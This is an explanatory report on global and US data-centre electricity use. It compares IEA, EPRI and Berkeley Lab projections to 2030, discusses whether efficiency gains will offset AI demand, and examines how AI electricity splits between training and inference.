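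World electricity consumption grew by 3% in 2025 to 28,600 TWh, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. Data centres accounted for 1.7% of the total and about 8% of the growth. Their share is much higher in some places because the industry is geographically concentrated. The United States, Europe and China together account for about 85% of data-centre consumption, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025).

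The IEA's projection for data centre electricity use in 2030 has changed little, from 945 TWh in April 2025 to 950 TWh in April 2026. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that the November 2026 *Outlook* raised it to roughly 1,000 TWh in the Stated Policies Scenario, which follows the policies that governments have already set out. Because the new figure is rounded, the increase could be somewhat smaller or larger than 5%.

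Growth slows in both projections. For total data center consumption to rise from 485 to 950 TWh in five years, it needs to grow about 14% a year. If it kept growing at 17% a year, it would reach about 1,060 TWh. In the April projection, AI-focused sites triple their consumption by 2030, which requires growth of about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. News reports sometimes confuse the two projections and describe AI's own demand as doubling.

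Investment suggests faster growth in electricity use. Capital spending by five technology companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected it to rise by another 75% in 2026. The IEA's satellite tracking showed that the capacity of data centres designed for AI had more than tripled in 18 months. But the IEA kept its outlook to 2030 almost the same because there are too few gas turbines, grid connections and memory chips to build everything companies want. It considers faster growth more plausible after 2030, once suppliers have expanded.

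Financing adds further uncertainty. Data centres now cost more than the companies can fund on their own, so construction depends on investors' expectations of AI's profits. In the main projection of the IEA's 2025 report, data centres would use about 3% of the world's electricity in 2035. In its higher case, they would use about 4.4%, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*.

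Data-centre emissions are likely to grow more slowly than electricity use. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that the November *Outlook* projects a 70% rise in emissions while consumption doubles, so emissions per kilowatt-hour would fall about 15%. Natural gas would supply around 60% of US data centres' electricity in 2030 and coal almost half of the electricity for Chinese AI sites, while renewables would supply around 70% in the European Union.

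Other global estimates are much higher than the IEA's. The Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy industry, included data centres in its *Statistical Review of World Energy* for the first time in 2026. It estimated that US data centres used nearly 313 TWh in 2025, nearly 40% of the world total, as McCarthy reports for Canary Media. That implies almost 800 TWh worldwide, over 60% more than the IEA's figure.

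A year's growth cannot explain the gap, because EPRI's estimate for the United States in 2024 is at most 192 TWh, and consumption would have had to rise by more than 60% to reach 313 TWh. The two organisations may count different sites or assume different loads. EPRI's lowest estimate of IT capacity for 2024 is 35 GW, which would have used 307 TWh if it had run at full power all year, so a different assumption about load is enough to produce a gap of this size.

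### The United States

Berkeley Lab's latest *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (June 2026) estimates that data centres will use 11.8% of US electricity in 2030, with scenarios from 9.5% to 15.3%. They now use about 4.5% and could account for more than 40% of the growth in demand over the next five years (Marshall, 2026, *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*).

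The main US projections can be set side by side:

| Projection | Based on | Year | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab, December 2024 | Equipment shipments | 2028 | 6.7–12.0% |
| EPRI, February 2026 | Construction plans | 2030 | 9–17% |
| Berkeley Lab, June 2026 | Equipment shipments | 2030 | 9.5–15.3% |

The two 2030 ranges are close even though they start from different data, which is some reassurance. EPRI's range extends higher because its high scenario includes every project in advanced planning, whether or not manufacturers can supply the servers. EPRI also counts cryptocurrency mining, which raises its total. A shock such as investors withdrawing from AI could still make both forecasts wrong, because companies would then cancel orders for both servers and buildings.

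Data centres' share of national electricity use depends partly on how much everyone else uses. A data-centre load of 500 TWh would be 11.9% of a national total of 4,200 TWh but 10.9% of 4,600 TWh. EPRI expects total US demand to grow by 2% to 3.6% a year, depending on data-centre demand, compared with 0.8% a year from 2019 to 2024.

Forecasts based on construction plans change quickly when developers announce new projects. EPRI's new range is about 60% higher than the one it published in 2024, mainly because developers announced and started so many projects in the 18 months before the update. The IEA's global projection rose by about 6% between April 2025 and November 2026. The two forecasts cover different areas, but the contrast suggests that the surge in plans has affected EPRI's forecast more than those that give more weight to supply limits.

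National shares also understate the effect on some states. Data centres already use more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity. EPRI's projected share for 2030 is 41–59% in its list of questions and answers and 39–57% in the brief by Blanford and colleagues, although both summarise the same study. In EPRI's medium scenario, data centres would use more than 20% of the electricity in seven more states, including Arizona, Iowa and Oregon.

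### The flat years, 2010 to 2018

Forecasters have misjudged data centres' electricity use before. In a 2020 paper in *Science*, Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated that computing in the world's data centres grew by 550% between 2010 and 2018, while electricity use grew by only 6%, to about 205 TWh. Electricity use per unit of computing therefore fell to about 16% of its 2010 level (1.06 ÷ 6.5), a decline of roughly 20% a year.

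Operators divided servers into virtual machines, so one physical server could do the work of several nearly idle ones. New servers used a much smaller share of their full-load power when idle, as the SPEC Power results show. Companies also moved work from small, poorly cooled server rooms to large cloud data centres. Moving a workload from a site with a PUE of 2.0 to one with a PUE of 1.1 cuts its total electricity use by 45%, even if the servers stay the same.

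Berkeley Lab's 2016 report expected US data center electricity use to stay almost flat until 2020. Its 2024 report found that use had tripled, from 58 TWh in 2014 to 176 TWh in 2023. The growth began around 2017, when operators started installing large numbers of GPU servers for AI. Some forecasts have been too high because efficiency gains offset the growth they expected, while others have been too low because they assumed use would stay flat just as it began to rise.

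### Will efficiency absorb the growth again?

Those who expect efficiency gains to limit electricity demand can point out that AI's energy efficiency is improving much faster than server efficiency did in the 2010s. The IEA says that the energy needed for an AI task of fixed difficulty has fallen at least tenfold a year, whereas ordinary computing took eight years to improve about sixfold. New models also regularly match the previous year's best with a fraction of the computation. Demand could level off too, because people can read only a limited number of answers, and chat already uses only a small part of the electricity at AI-focused sites.

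The case against starts with the fact that consumption has kept rising through these gains:

electricity = amount of AI work × energy per unit of work

A large part of the energy saved per unit of work at AI-focused sites in 2025 clearly went into more work and heavier tasks. If energy per unit of work had fallen tenfold across all these sites while their electricity use rose by half, the amount of work would have grown about 15-fold. The actual growth was smaller, because the sites also train models and run other systems that did not improve as quickly. The IEA reports that the main model providers tripled their active users in a year and increased their revenue fivefold.

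The disagreement is about how strongly AI use responds to a lower price, which economists measure as the price elasticity of demand. If the price and energy use of a task both fall tenfold and the elasticity is 0.5, AI use grows about threefold and total electricity use falls by about two thirds. At an elasticity of 1, electricity use stays the same. At 1.5, AI use grows about 32-fold and electricity use more than triples. Nobody has measured the elasticity for AI as a whole, and it could fall as the most valuable uses become saturated. Agents may keep it high for longer than chat would, because they can work without anyone reading each step.

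Chip shortages make growth in electricity use more likely over the next few years. When customers want more AI than a company's chips can produce, the company uses a faster model to serve more requests on the same chips, and the site draws about as much power as before. Greater efficiency would cut electricity use only if operators ran out of worthwhile work and left chips idle or stopped ordering more. The efficiency gains of the 2010s also came partly from reducing waste that AI sites never had. A site with a PUE of 1.1 can save at most another 9% of its electricity by eliminating all its overhead.

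However, if AI-focused sites tripled their electricity use by 2030 while energy per unit of work fell tenfold every year, the work done would have to grow 300,000-fold. Either efficiency will improve more slowly, or tasks will become vastly larger, or the projection is too high. EPRI expects that efficiency may not fully offset new demand in the near term and considers the period after 2030 much less predictable. The evidence supports that judgement, since the orders and construction that will determine most of the load to 2030 are already under way.

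### AI-focused sites and AI use

The IEA's figure for AI-focused data centres covers all the electricity used at those sites, including for cooling, storage and any conventional computing. It leaves out the accelerators in ordinary data centres, where cloud companies also run AI for their customers.

The two errors have opposite effects on the estimate, and their sizes are unknown. If AI accounted for 90% of the 155 TWh that AI-focused sites used in 2025 (about 140 TWh) and 5% of the 330 TWh used at other sites, its total would be about 156 TWh, almost the same as the IEA's figure. If AI's share at the other sites were 20%, the total would be about 206 TWh, a third higher.

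EPRI estimates that AI uses 15–25% of US data-centre electricity, or 27 to 48 TWh on its 2024 totals. The IEA's figures put AI-focused sites at about 25% of data-centre electricity worldwide in 2024 and 32% in 2025. These percentages are not strictly comparable, because EPRI's covers AI work in the United States and the IEA's covers whole AI-focused sites worldwide. Either way, conventional computing still used most of the electricity in data centres in 2025, while AI accounted for most of the growth.

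### Training, experiments and inference

Many papers and articles state that inference takes more than 90% of AI's electricity. Niu and colleagues, for example, attribute the figure to industry reports. They credit a 2019 text by three employees of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and describe it as a report on the lifecycle of large language models. The text came out three years before ChatGPT, when the typical machine-learning service recommended products, recognised speech or sorted images. Those models took little computation to train, and companies used them constantly.

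The AWS text was a talk about Inferentia, a chip the company had designed for inference. AWS's marketing at the time used the 90% figure for the cost of running machine-learning applications, which the company had a reason to emphasise. Later writers extended the figure from cost to energy, and from the applications of 2019 to today's language models.

Measured energy records from the same period gave a lower share. Google's David Patterson and colleagues reported in 2022 that inference used about three fifths of the company's machine-learning energy in each year from 2019 to 2021, and training about two fifths. The figures cover work from search ranking to research, but they come from one company and predate ChatGPT.

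A frontier developer can have the opposite pattern. Epoch AI estimated from press reports on OpenAI's finances that the company spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and training and $2 billion to inference. Most of the $5 billion paid for experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of released models. This fits Ostrovsky's estimate that experiments use several times as much computation as the final run.

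Spending is an imperfect guide to energy use because prices per chip-hour vary, but it is good enough to rule out a 90% share for inference at OpenAI that year. It is much weaker evidence about AI in general. At $2 per accelerator-hour and 1.28 kW per accelerator, $7 billion would buy computing that uses about 4.5 TWh, or 4% of what AI-focused sites used in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate also excludes inference that other companies run on their own account.

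Grok 4's training run used an estimated 310 GWh, or 0.2% of the electricity that AI-focused sites used in 2025. If developers completed ten runs of that size in a year and used five times as much electricity again on experiments, the total would be almost 19 TWh, or 12% of the sites' electricity use. Reaching half would take more than 40 such runs, with their experiments. Developers have probably trained larger models since, and smaller companies train models too, so the true share could be well above 12%. The calculation still suggests that most of the electricity goes to something other than frontier training. The most likely use is inference, including the models behind advertising, search and recommendations, but idle accelerators and many smaller training jobs must also account for some of it.

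The balance has probably moved towards inference since 2024. The IEA reported in 2026 that providers' revenue had grown fivefold, and this growth came from people and companies using finished models. Revenue does not translate directly into electricity use, because energy per token is falling, and developers have also increased their research computing. Niu and colleagues also cite a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that over 80% of data-centre accelerators will be dedicated to inference by 2028, which is still below the 90% that writers have repeated since 2019.

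Developers could narrow the range by publishing the accelerator-hours they use for each kind of work, but they would first have to agree on the categories. For example, an engineer would count the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning as inference, but an accountant would count them as training because no customer receives them.
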